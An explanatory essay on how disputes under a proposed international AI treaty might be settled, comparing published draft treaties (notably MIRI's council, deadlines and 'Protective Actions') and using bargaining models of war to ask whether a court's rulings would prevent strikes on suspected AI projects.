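# An international court for disputes under an AI treaty, and the cost of a late ruling

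## What an AI treaty would restrict and how states settle treaty disputes

An AI treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits or supervises the development of advanced AI. No treaty of this kind is in force. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed several since 2023, many out of fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all mental work. Several proposals include a standing body (here called the court) that would decide whether a state has broken the rules. No such court exists. The case for one is that states may turn to force if they cannot get an accusation settled, and that AI develops so fast that a slow ruling could come after the harm.

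### What the proposals would restrict

Most proposals begin with the training run, the computation that produces or changes an AI model. Its size is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. A thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and found that most set a threshold in FLOP and regulate whatever exceeds it. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and outsiders have some hope of detecting and counting it because few firms make the chips.

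The proposals disagree about where to set the limit on training compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put it at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add further tiers. Under Bilge's draft, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. The limits would also have to change over time, since better algorithms produce the same model with less computation. Miotti and Wasil want states to meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers suggest every couple of months.

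*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an annotated draft treaty, covers training runs, clusters of AI chips and some kinds of research. Its drafters call many of their numbers guesses. They expect that such details might be set outside the treaty, as they are under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where each country settles its inspection arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). That makes the rules easier to update, but it also gives a state more room to argue that it never agreed to a particular number.

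Proposals differ on who would check compliance. PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency, and Bilge wants a commission. Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that would certify whole countries, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues favour a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, with authority to pause development. Their auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and risk management. States would presumably also monitor each other by national technical means, which are their own satellites and other intelligence tools. A treaty could add challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request.

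Testing is the weak point of these proposals. Britain's institute has itself said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so a treaty has to settle whom the doubt counts against, and the proposals differ. Luca Righetti wants tests whose results would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want the developer to supply evidence of safety. A court would face the same choice when it set its standard of proof, which is how sure it must be before it finds a breach. Counting doubt against the developer will lead to some wrongful pauses, in which the halted work turns out to have been lawful, while counting it against the accuser will let some dangerous work continue.

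### Four kinds of dispute

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and later trains the finished model further with another 4 × 10²³. Each stage is under the limit, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over it. Both governments accept these figures but dispute the meaning of the rule. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers already disagree about whether a threshold should count only the initial training or later stages too.

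Other disputes are about **whether something happened**. Suppose satellite pictures show new power lines and cooling equipment at an undeclared site. The accuser alleges a secret training run, while the site's owner insists that the machines forecast the weather. Somebody has to examine the chips and the records of what ran on them, because reading the treaty can't settle which account is true.

Suppose everyone agrees that a university group exceeded the limit by two per cent through a counting error. States may still disagree about how serious the breach is, which matters because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets them suspend or end a treaty over a "material breach", chiefly the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. One government may call the two per cent a clerical slip, while another, which perhaps wanted to leave the treaty anyway, may call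 it material.

Finally, governments may dispute **whether a response was lawful**. A state that believes a rival has cheated might cut off chip exports that it had promised in a trade agreement, or disable the rival's data centre with a cyberattack. International law permits countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts taken in response to another state's breach, as long as they are proportionate and involve no armed force. The export ban might meet those conditions. An attack that wrecked the data centre would be much harder to defend, and would give the accused state a complaint of its own.

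One incident can easily raise all of these questions, and different people are needed to answer them. Engineers and inspectors can find out what ran on a cluster, while lawyers interpret the treaty's clauses. How serious a breach is remains partly a political judgement, which is one reason governments are reluctant to leave it to judges.

### From negotiation to a standing court

The United Nations Charter requires states to seek a peaceful settlement to any dispute that might endanger peace, but lets them choose the method. The main methods differ in how much control a state gives up.

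A state gives up almost no control over the outcome in **negotiation**. Either side can refuse an offer, stall or walk out, and a treaty can at most set deadlines. Under China's free trade agreement with Serbia, published by China's Ministry of Commerce, a state has ten days to answer a request for consultations, and talks must begin within 30 days, or 15 in urgent matters. If the state misses those deadlines, the complainant may ask for an arbitral tribunal. The two states can also use mediation at any time, but only if both agree.

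In **fact-finding**, outsiders report only what happened, and the governments remain free to decide how to respond. In October 1904, Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and Britain and Russia came close to war. An international commission of admirals reported its findings in February 1905, and Russia paid compensation even though the findings were not binding.

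In a **vote in a political organ**, a council of member states can reach a decision that the accused state opposes. The UN Security Council is the best-known example. Its members don't have to give legal reasons and may vote for their allies, so a state with allies on the council, or with a veto, still has considerable protection.

Arbitration and courts are both forms of adjudication, in which a third party decides a dispute on law and evidence, and its decision binds the states involved. In arbitration, the parties help choose the arbitrators, usually for a single case. Choosing them takes time, and a reluctant government can prolong the process.

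A **standing court** removes most of that influence. Its judges and procedure are in place before a dispute begins, so it can issue an interim order, a temporary binding order made before the final judgment, early in the case. States are considering a similar change for disputes between foreign investors and governments, which mostly go to arbitrators chosen case by case. UNCITRAL's *Draft statute of a standing mechanism* (2025), from the UN's commission on trade law, sets out a permanent body for these disputes. An AI treaty could combine several of these methods, with talks first, then inspectors, and judges only if both fail. The published drafts vary a good deal in how much of this sequence they include.

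### Consent, and the lack of police

An international court can hear a case only between states that have consented to its authority. A national court can summon people without their consent because a legislature gave it authority over everyone in the territory, but no legislature has authority over states.

States can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in The Hague, often called the World Court, in several ways. Two governments can agree to submit an existing dispute, or they can join a treaty with a clause that sends future disputes to the court. A state can also file a general declaration accepting the court's authority, which applies only towards other states that have done the same. Jurisdiction under a treaty clause or declaration is called compulsory, which is slightly misleading because the state has consented in advance and need not be asked again. The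 United States withdrew its general declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had sued it, and China has none. In practice, an AI treaty would therefore have to rely on a clause of its own to give the court jurisdiction.

States may not accept compulsory arbitration in an AI treaty. Negotiators often write dispute clauses with weak defaults. In UN environment treaty talks, Saudi Arabia proposed an article, published by the UN Environment Programme, that would oblige parties only to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means. A party could declare in writing that it accepted arbitration, but only "in relation to any Party accepting the same obligation". A government that expected accusations could avoid arbitration by never filing the declaration. China accepted compulsory arbitration over trade in its agreement with Serbia, but that does not show that China or the United States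 would accept it over their most advanced computing.

Even when states consent to have the World Court hear a case, the court cannot enforce its judgment. It has no police and cannot seize a data centre. UN members promise in the Charter to obey the court's judgments in their own cases. If one fails to, the other party may go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The United States vetoed such action in 1986, after losing to Nicaragua. An unenforced judgment still has some force because it shows states outside the dispute who was in the right. This makes it easier for them to join sanctions and harder for the loser to present the sanctions as aggression.

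### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China, whose consent would matter most, have started to talk about AI but have announced no limits on its development and no procedure for disputes. Accounts differ on what Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describing a "protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue". *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), from the news service MLex, goes further and reports that the two governments agreed on "shared guardrails" for the most powerful models. The official wording is the safer guide, but the two governments did not give the dialogue equal publicity. According to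 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced it as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson said (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). That month Trump and Xi also agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which puts the next meeting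 in mid-December. An alert system could help at the earliest stage of a dispute, when one government needs to ask another what is happening, but it can't settle the dispute if the answer isn't believable.

MacCarthy and Schonander think both sides in the talks should exchange testing methods and act in parallel, without aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms until they have rebuilt some trust. This would avoid disputes about compliance only because neither side would have obligations to comply with. A more practical obstacle, according to Asia Society, is that the officials with authority in both governments cannot evaluate advanced models, and most of the people able to evaluate them lack authority. A court would face the same problem whenever it needed evidence from a government or wanted an order carried out.

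China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) now has a signed agreement. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members and China was the first to ratify, as Cao and Sun (2026) reported from a ministry briefing in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The ministry's account of the agreement covers the organisation's aims and seat, but mentions no disputes clause, inspections or limits on training. The agreement may still have a disputes clause, since founding agreements often do and a short official summary might well omit it. But such a clause would normally cover disputes about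 the founding agreement itself, not whether a member trained a forbidden model. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang argues that WAICO should have binding standards, compliance monitoring and dispute resolution.

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no ceiling on training. Its disputes clause requires the parties to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the conference of member states, and no party can take another to court under the treaty.

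The newest initiatives are looser still. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. That would be quick compared with the IAEA, the model that treaty proposals cite most readily. Its statute was approved almost three years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a December 1953 speech.

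## How published AI treaty drafts would handle a dispute

Governments have not negotiated limits on AI, so the only draft treaties with such limits come from researchers and campaigners. The simplest draft covers disputes in a single sentence. The most detailed sets deadlines in hours, includes a voting council, permits military strikes, and leaves the decision to governments rather than judges.

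### Drafts that leave the method open

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. Scholefield and colleagues credit this draft jointly to Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would require states that disagree about what the treaty means or how it applies to consult each other and seek a settlement by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice", which adds little to what the UN Charter already requires.

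Under Miotti's draft, a government suspicious of the undeclared site with new power lines and cooling equipment could call the other government on a hotline for national leaders, raise the matter at a yearly conference in Geneva and report its suspicion to the UN Security Council. It could not get inspectors into the building, because the parties promise only to negotiate about access for independent evaluators and about an agency that would verify compliance. If the accused state kept insisting that the machines forecast the weather, the accuser would have only its satellite pictures as evidence, and the United States and China could each veto action by the Security Council.

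Another provision that might help requires each state to prepare and test an emergency plan for stopping a training run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards. A government that had tested its plan could switch off a disputed run while the two sides talked, but nobody outside the country could order it to do so.

In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* through the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. A protocol to the convention would sort AI by risk. Some models would need a licence, riskier ones could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and states would prohibit the most dangerous until adequate safeguards existed. To run this system, the protocol could include a council for political decisions, a commission of scientific advisers, an agency to monitor compliance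 and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes".

The proposal usefully separates the council from the adjudicator. Politicians would set the rules, and someone else would decide whether a particular state had broken them. The plan would need an adjudicator because its limits depend on judgement. Scholefield and colleagues describe the line above which only the joint laboratory may build models as a qualitative threshold of "tolerable" risk, and nobody can tell whether a risk is tolerable by counting chips. The proposal's list of bodies includes an adjudication mechanism but does not specify whether it would be a panel chosen for one case, a permanent court or something in between, or whether its rulings would be binding. States might also join the convention but not the protocol, as the United States did when it joined the UN climate convention but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol.

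Some accounts of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues that the campaign group ControlAI promotes, mention a dedicated International AI Tribunal, but its authors' own summary does not. It describes national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, followed by international institutions strong enough to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. A tribunal would fit into that second phase, but the summary does not cover who would sit on one, what it could order or how soon. The plan's early measures rely on national regulators that are independent of politics. A rival country might doubt that independence, particularly if the regulator is in a one-party state, so an outside body would have to check the regulators' work.

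### What MIRI's drafts settle in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, has published two versions of a much fuller treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the other version, a paper called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. The two share most of the wording of their fifteen articles but set up very different institutions. The book draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all member states, an Executive Council of fifteen governments, and a secretariat of inspectors and engineers under a director-general. Of the institutions in the two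 drafts, this council comes closest to a body that could rule against a powerful state.

Both drafts set numerical limits that would prevent some disputes, and those limits would rule out the weather-forecasting defence. The book draft gives every state 120 days from the treaty's start to move its larger clusters of AI chips into facilities that it has declared to the agency. A cluster counts as larger if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft's examples include "every supercomputer". A weather centre with a supercomputer at an undeclared site would therefore be in breach whatever the machine was computing, and inspectors would only need to establish that it was there.

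The two-stage training run is a harder case. MIRI's drafts set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training that follows the initial stage. The second stage in the earlier example used 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so it breaks the rule even without being added to the first. But *An International Agreement* explains in its notes that the lower limit is meant for models that already existed when the treaty began. A government could argue from those notes that its new model is exempt, and its accuser could reply that the article contains no such exception.

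Rules on research leave much more room for argument, because they depend on questions such as whether a new method would make AI development more efficient. Under the book draft, the agency's own staff answer these questions first. A Research Controls division, to which each member state sends a representative, classifies research as controlled or banned and answers questions about where the line falls. It can also propose moving the line, and may well need to, because researchers will keep inventing things the original categories did not anticipate.

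### Six days of deadlines

A government that files a complaint about the undeclared site must notify the accused state and send the complaint to the agency's director-general and council. Under the book draft, the accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days from the filing to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, it can ask the council to help settle the matter and can request a challenge inspection. The council may have the secretariat gather documents or hold closed technical sessions. If a majority approves an inspection, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the call. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The council then decides whether there was a breach.

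| Step in the book draft | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Accused state acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours |
| Accused state explains itself | 5 days |
| Council votes on a challenge inspection | None |
| Both governments approve the inspectors | None |
| Accused state opens the site | 24 hours after the call |
| Inspectors finish and report | None |
| Council decides whether there was a breach | None |
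| Accused state carries out what the council requires | None |

The fixed limits add up to six days, since the five days for an explanation include the 36 hours for an acknowledgement. If the five days start only at the acknowledgement, which the wording might allow, the total is seven and a half. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, the drafters' commentary, explains that they halved the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention because digital developments spread so quickly, and that even five may be too many.

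Shortening the time limits further would not do much, because they mostly bind the accused state. The council has no deadline for either of its two votes, so it could spend an afternoon or several months on each and still comply with the treaty. The book draft has a faster rule for changes to technical limits, such as the FLOP threshold. If the council cannot reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, it votes. The paragraph containing this rule first refers to "matters of substance" in general, so a complainant might argue that it covers disputes too, but the rest is plainly about accepting or rejecting changes. Extending the 24-hour rule to accusations would be an easy improvement.

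A government in a hurry can skip the first five days. Any member state may request a challenge inspection on credible information without first filing a complaint, and the only fixed time limit is then the 24 hours for access. The accused state can still stall, because both it and the accuser must approve the inspection team. The agency keeps lists of approved inspectors, which should settle most names in advance, but the draft has no provision for a government that suddenly objects to everyone on the list. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, though the council can raise the cap by majority vote. A large country with hundreds of data centres might reach the cap in some years.

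A training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could begin on the day of the complaint and finish within six days, before the inspectors arrived. According to *An International Agreement*, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, about 1,900 chips could perform 10²⁴ in six days. They would have cost nearly $60 million in 2025, which a government or large company could easily afford. In practice a violator would need more chips, because this rough estimate is based on chips running close to their full rated speed.

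The agency can act much faster against training it already knows about. Developers must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the book draft lets the agency order a pause without a vote or hearing. This is the closest thing in the draft to an interim order, but it lasts until the agency itself considers the run safe. A government that thought the pause wrongful would have trouble challenging it, because the dispute procedure is designed for accusations against another state and has no equivalent for accusations against the agency.

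### Voting on a council of fifteen

Five of the council's seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The other ten go to governments elected for two-year terms, with regard to geographical balance. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If China were accused, it would need seven other members to withhold their support to block an inspection, whereas it could block a Security Council resolution alone. The five permanent members could not pass a decision by themselves even if they all agreed, so the elected governments would usually decide the outcome.

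The book draft is not entirely clear about how many votes a decision needs. A challenge inspection requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight of the fifteen members. A finding of breach requires only "a majority". The council can meet with two-thirds of its members, so if only ten attend, six votes might be enough to find a state in breach. Six members could also block any decision by staying away, because the remaining nine would be too few to meet. The five permanent members would need just one elected member to join them in such a boycott.

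The voting thresholds also seem to be in the wrong order. Recommending that states use force against another country takes a simple majority, while appointing or dismissing the director-general, or granting an exemption from the training limits for something like medical AI, takes two-thirds of the votes.

The draft has no recusal rule, so both the accuser and the accused may vote if they hold seats on the council. (Annex A, which should contain the details of the council's membership, does not exist yet.) The accused's vote would have a limited effect on the result. If a finding needs eight votes out of fifteen, the accuser needs eight votes in favour whether the accused votes against or does not vote. If it needs a majority of those voting, the accused's vote matters only when the others favour the finding by one vote. For example, a result of five to four in favour would become a five-five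 tie, and the finding would fail.

The larger problem is that the book draft doesn't exclude an accused council member from the council's deliberations. The member would be present while the council discussed whether to inspect its site, so it would learn of the plan well before the 24 hours began. The draft requires the agency to protect secrets that governments share with it, but the accused member might still see the intelligence behind the accusation. A government with good satellites or a well-placed spy might therefore hold back its best evidence, and the council would vote without it.

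Excluding the accused government from the meeting would fix the leak, but it would not make the remaining governments impartial. The draft allows an inspection on "credible information" but sets no standard of proof for finding a violation, so each council member, or its foreign ministry, would decide how much evidence is enough.

### Force before a ruling

Once the council finds a breach, the book draft allows it to require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". The same list applies to every kind of breach, including a state's mistreatment of a whistleblower, and the article on disputes does not require the council to match the remedy to the offence. The draft also relies on other governments to carry out the harsher measures. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* suggests that the council could take its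 recommendations to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Permanent members of the Security Council could veto them there, although the draft removed the veto from its own council.

Protective Actions are attacks on AI development, such as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chip clusters and military strikes on data centres. They go well beyond ordinary countermeasures, which exclude armed force. Article XII allows a state to take them against members and non-members of the treaty when there is credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in violation of the rules, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate and should be a last resort. The attacker must publish a statement of its targets, its purpose and the conditions on which it will stop, and must not use the attack to take territory or change a regime.

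A state can take Protective Actions without a ruling, and it decides for itself whether its evidence is credible. Except in urgent cases, it should try other measures first. The book draft mentions trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but not the treaty's own dispute procedure. The list isn't exhaustive, and the opening article describes dispute resolution as a way to avoid unnecessary Protective Actions, so a cautious government might feel bound to use the procedure. But the text does not clearly require this, and a government ready to launch an air strike would probably conclude that it doesn't have to.

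Under the treaty's definitions, a project that exceeds the training limits without the agency's permission is presumed to be aiming for superintelligence, which makes the attacker's case easier. The presumption would cover the university group that overshot by two per cent because of a counting error. Bombing the group would still be disproportionate, but the attacker would not have to prove what the researchers intended. This rule makes sense if one secret project could kill everyone, but much less sense if most breaches turn out to be mistakes.

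Members agree not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative, or to answer them with reprisals or sanctions, even when they are the target. The Executive Council decides whether a strike was measured, reviewing each action afterwards with no deadline. The target can also file a complaint about misuse, and the attacker then has five days to explain itself. A government whose main data centre is on fire seems unlikely to wait for that explanation before responding.

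The review has two further weaknesses. The council may be judging an attack that it recommended. And if it finds the attack unjustified, the remedies are those for breaches of the AI rules, such as extra monitoring and sanctions, which don't include compensation. A state whose lawful data centre was mistakenly destroyed would have no stated right to the cost of rebuilding.

*An International Agreement* argues in its notes for making the threat of force explicit, though similar treaties often leave it implicit. It says that deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what will provoke an attack, and that writing the threat down lets the treaty limit it. This seems partly right, since states have bombed nuclear sites without any treaty to restrain them. But an explicit clause gives an attacker a legal justification it would otherwise lack, and a suspicious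 government may invoke it sooner. That justification could also be challenged, because the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and overrides conflicting treaties, and because a country outside the AI treaty has not consented to its terms.

The notes express hope that a timetable of hours and days will be fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act. That hope is less reasonable because the timetable does not apply to the ruling itself. The notes also acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state that believes its security is at stake.

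### A council of two

*An International Agreement* keeps the deadlines and the article on Protective Actions but replaces the fifteen-member council with one that starts with two members, the United States and China. Other governments may join later if the council's members agree, and until then the council can invite some of them to its discussions without a vote. Decisions such as approving an inspection require consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that replaces the agency's secretariat. The paper also drops the yearly conference of all member states, leaving only a review conference every three years.

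The veto changes the outcome of the most important disputes. If the undeclared site is in China and the United States requests an inspection, China can refuse, and the 24-hour deadline for access never starts. A finding that China had breached the treaty would also need China's agreement. Between the two countries, the procedure amounts to negotiation with deadlines for the first replies. If the talks failed, the United States could still impose sanctions or, under Article XII, attack. The veto might therefore make force more likely, because it blocks the peaceful steps but not an attack. It would also protect the attacker, since the council could not find an American strike unjustified unless the United States agreed.

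The council of two could be severe on every other country. Brazil, for example, would have no vote in it and could wait up to three years for a conference where it could object. If both members agreed that Brazil had cheated, they could order it to hand over its chips. They could also amend the treaty without Brazil's consent, whereas under the book draft any member state can block an amendment. Brazil could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters before leaving, and could still face Protective Actions afterwards. An ally of Washington or Beijing would have much less to fear, as long as its patron was willing to use the veto.

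The paper compensates for its weak council by giving the two powers more ways to check on each other. Each runs its own verification effort, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be present before any training run above 10²² FLOP, and both would have to approve it in writing. Either could refuse or require changes, so a rival acting in bad faith could delay an honestly declared project for months. A single objection also stops the inspection of a suspected secret site, which means a state that hides its projects could use its own veto to keep inspectors out.

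The drafts also differ on whether work may go ahead when a decision is late. Under the book draft, a developer who reports a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may proceed if the agency has not responded within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice, though governments may appeal against excessive delay. *An International Agreement* requires both inspectors to sign before the work can go ahead, which is safer if the model turns out to be dangerous but causes needless delay if it is harmless.

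*An International Agreement* appeared again in July 2026, in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Its abstract still describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification central because the parties lack trust in each other. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) presents the text as an example of an agreement that could work, so the drafters may well accept other institutions.

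### Why a council and not judges

MIRI's drafters give two reasons for their small council. *An International Agreement* says it reflects "underlying geopolitical realities," because any AI treaty needs the United States and China, and both will expect control over it. The paper adds that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve a change. The drafters say they modeled the council on the IAEA board that oversees nuclear inspections, and they borrowed the dispute procedure from the treaty on chemical weapons.

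These are good reasons to keep the council small, but they aren't a case against judges. Changing the rules and deciding whether someone has broken them are different jobs, and three judges could meet as quickly as two governments. The point about geopolitical realities is stronger, because a great power that insists on a veto over inspections is very unlikely to accept a court that can rule against it. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* mentions that the chemical weapons treaty also encourages states to take disputes to the World Court, but it doesn't explain why the draft's own article on disputes has no such provision.

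Whether the council of two could work depends mostly on what the two governments believe about superintelligence. MIRI regards the race to build it as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from creating machines that escape human control, so the paper calls the incentive to cheat "illusory". If leaders in Washington and Beijing both came to think this, most accusations would arise from bad information, and each side would have good reason to let the other inspect. Consensus might then be enough. But if one government believed that it could control a superintelligence and that its rival could not, it would have a strong reason to cheat, and it could use its council seat to block the inspection.

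## How a suspected breach can lead to armed conflict, and whether rulings prevent it

The case for a court assumes that an unsettled accusation could lead to war. This isn't obvious, because war is expensive and governments can usually find a cheaper settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Both states therefore do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The same reasoning applies to land, influence and anything else that states can divide or trade.

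### Why states miss a cheaper deal

James Fearon, an American political scientist, found two main reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to lie about it. If both states in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Talking may not correct the mistake, because a weak state would also claim to be strong. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan couldn't explain this to the Russians, because they would have had no reason to believe it and could have used any details to prepare.

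The other reason is that states can't always commit to a bargain. Suppose both governments agree on the facts, including that one of them is growing stronger. The rising state promises restraint, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to demand more, and nobody can hold it to its word. The weakening state may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. According to Fearon, it attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

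In Fearon's model, the weakening state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the damage war would do to the weakening state, and δ is how much that state values next year relative to this year. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the rival's chances will rise from 50 to 60 per cent. The left side is then 0.04 and the right side 0.01c, so the weakening state attacks if c is below 4. Holding everything in dispute for ever is worth 10 on this scale, so the state would accept damage worth nearly 40 per cent of the whole prize to prevent a fairly small shift in power. The model probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes the rising state can dictate terms as soon as it is stronger. Fearon doubted that fear of a rising Russia was enough to cause the First World War, although it made Germany more willing to risk one.

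Both problems would affect a dispute over advanced AI. Satellites can show roughly how large a data centre is, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory, points out that it is far harder to tell from outside which algorithms run there. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could easily reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

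The commitment problem might be worse still. The essay puts the chance at more than 50 per cent that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over all others, and that country could then ignore any earlier promise. Fearon is less worried. Rendall and colleagues cite his argument that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that could protect a rival's nuclear forces, but reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

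Only one country can have a decisive advantage, but two rivals could agree to share the wealth that superintelligence produced, or even draw lots for the right to build it, if the loser could trust the winner to keep the agreement. Fearon considered indivisible prizes as a third possible cause of war but found this explanation less convincing, and Powell (2006) argued that such cases are really commitment problems.

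A court could do more about private information than about broken promises. Its inspectors could find out what a cluster had been doing and report to the judges in closed session, so an honest government could clear itself without publishing its secrets. Holding a rising state to its promises takes power as well as information. Fearon compares states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but have no sheriff to stop either from shooting the other in the back. A court with no means of enforcement could determine which state attacked first, but its ruling would do little for the state that had been attacked.

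### When suspicion makes a strike worthwhile

Suppose state A suspects state B of secretly building a decisive AI system. On a scale from 0 to 1, striking now is worth 0.5 to A. Waiting is worth 0.6 if B is honest and 0.1 if B is cheating. If A puts the probability of cheating at q, waiting is worth 0.6(1 − q) + 0.1q, or 0.6 − 0.5q. Striking is therefore better for A than waiting whenever q exceeds 0.2, even if A believes B is probably honest.

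If A fully trusts an acquittal, its suspicion falls to zero, waiting is worth 0.6, and it no longer has a motive to strike. An imperfect court can also remove that motive. If A's suspicion starts at 30 per cent and the court always clears honest states, A will accept an acquittal even if the court misses just over half of all cheats. If it starts at 60 per cent, the court can miss no more than one cheat in six. A court that heard the dispute only after months of public accusations had raised A's suspicion would therefore need far better evidence than one that heard it early.

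A finding of guilt, by contrast, favours an attack. A now knows that B is cheating, so waiting is worth only 0.1, while a strike is worth 0.5. The ruling prevents the attack only if A expects B's programme to stop. If the programme stops with probability h, and stopping it makes B as safe as an honest state, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.5h. This exceeds the value of a strike only when h is above 80 per cent. A government that doubted whether its rival would obey the court, or whether inspectors could find every chip, might easily put the probability lower.

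A court that establishes the facts but can't stop the programme may therefore cause some attacks. If A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is cheating, it doesn't attack when there is no court. With a perfectly accurate court, there is a 10 per cent chance that A learns B is cheating and attacks. The table shows the expected results for 100 disputes at each level of suspicion.

| A's suspicion before the case | Strikes with no court | Strikes with a court that only finds facts | Strikes with a court that also stops cheats |
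|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 |

Fact-finding alone prevents most strikes when suspicion is moderate, fewer when it is high, and none when the accuser would have waited anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* raises the same worry about transparency in general, since a country that learns more about its rival's AI may become more alarmed. This is a reason to give a court strong powers to halt work, or to pair it with someone who has them. It is a weak reason to keep governments ignorant, because the ten strikes in the first row are all against states that were cheating.

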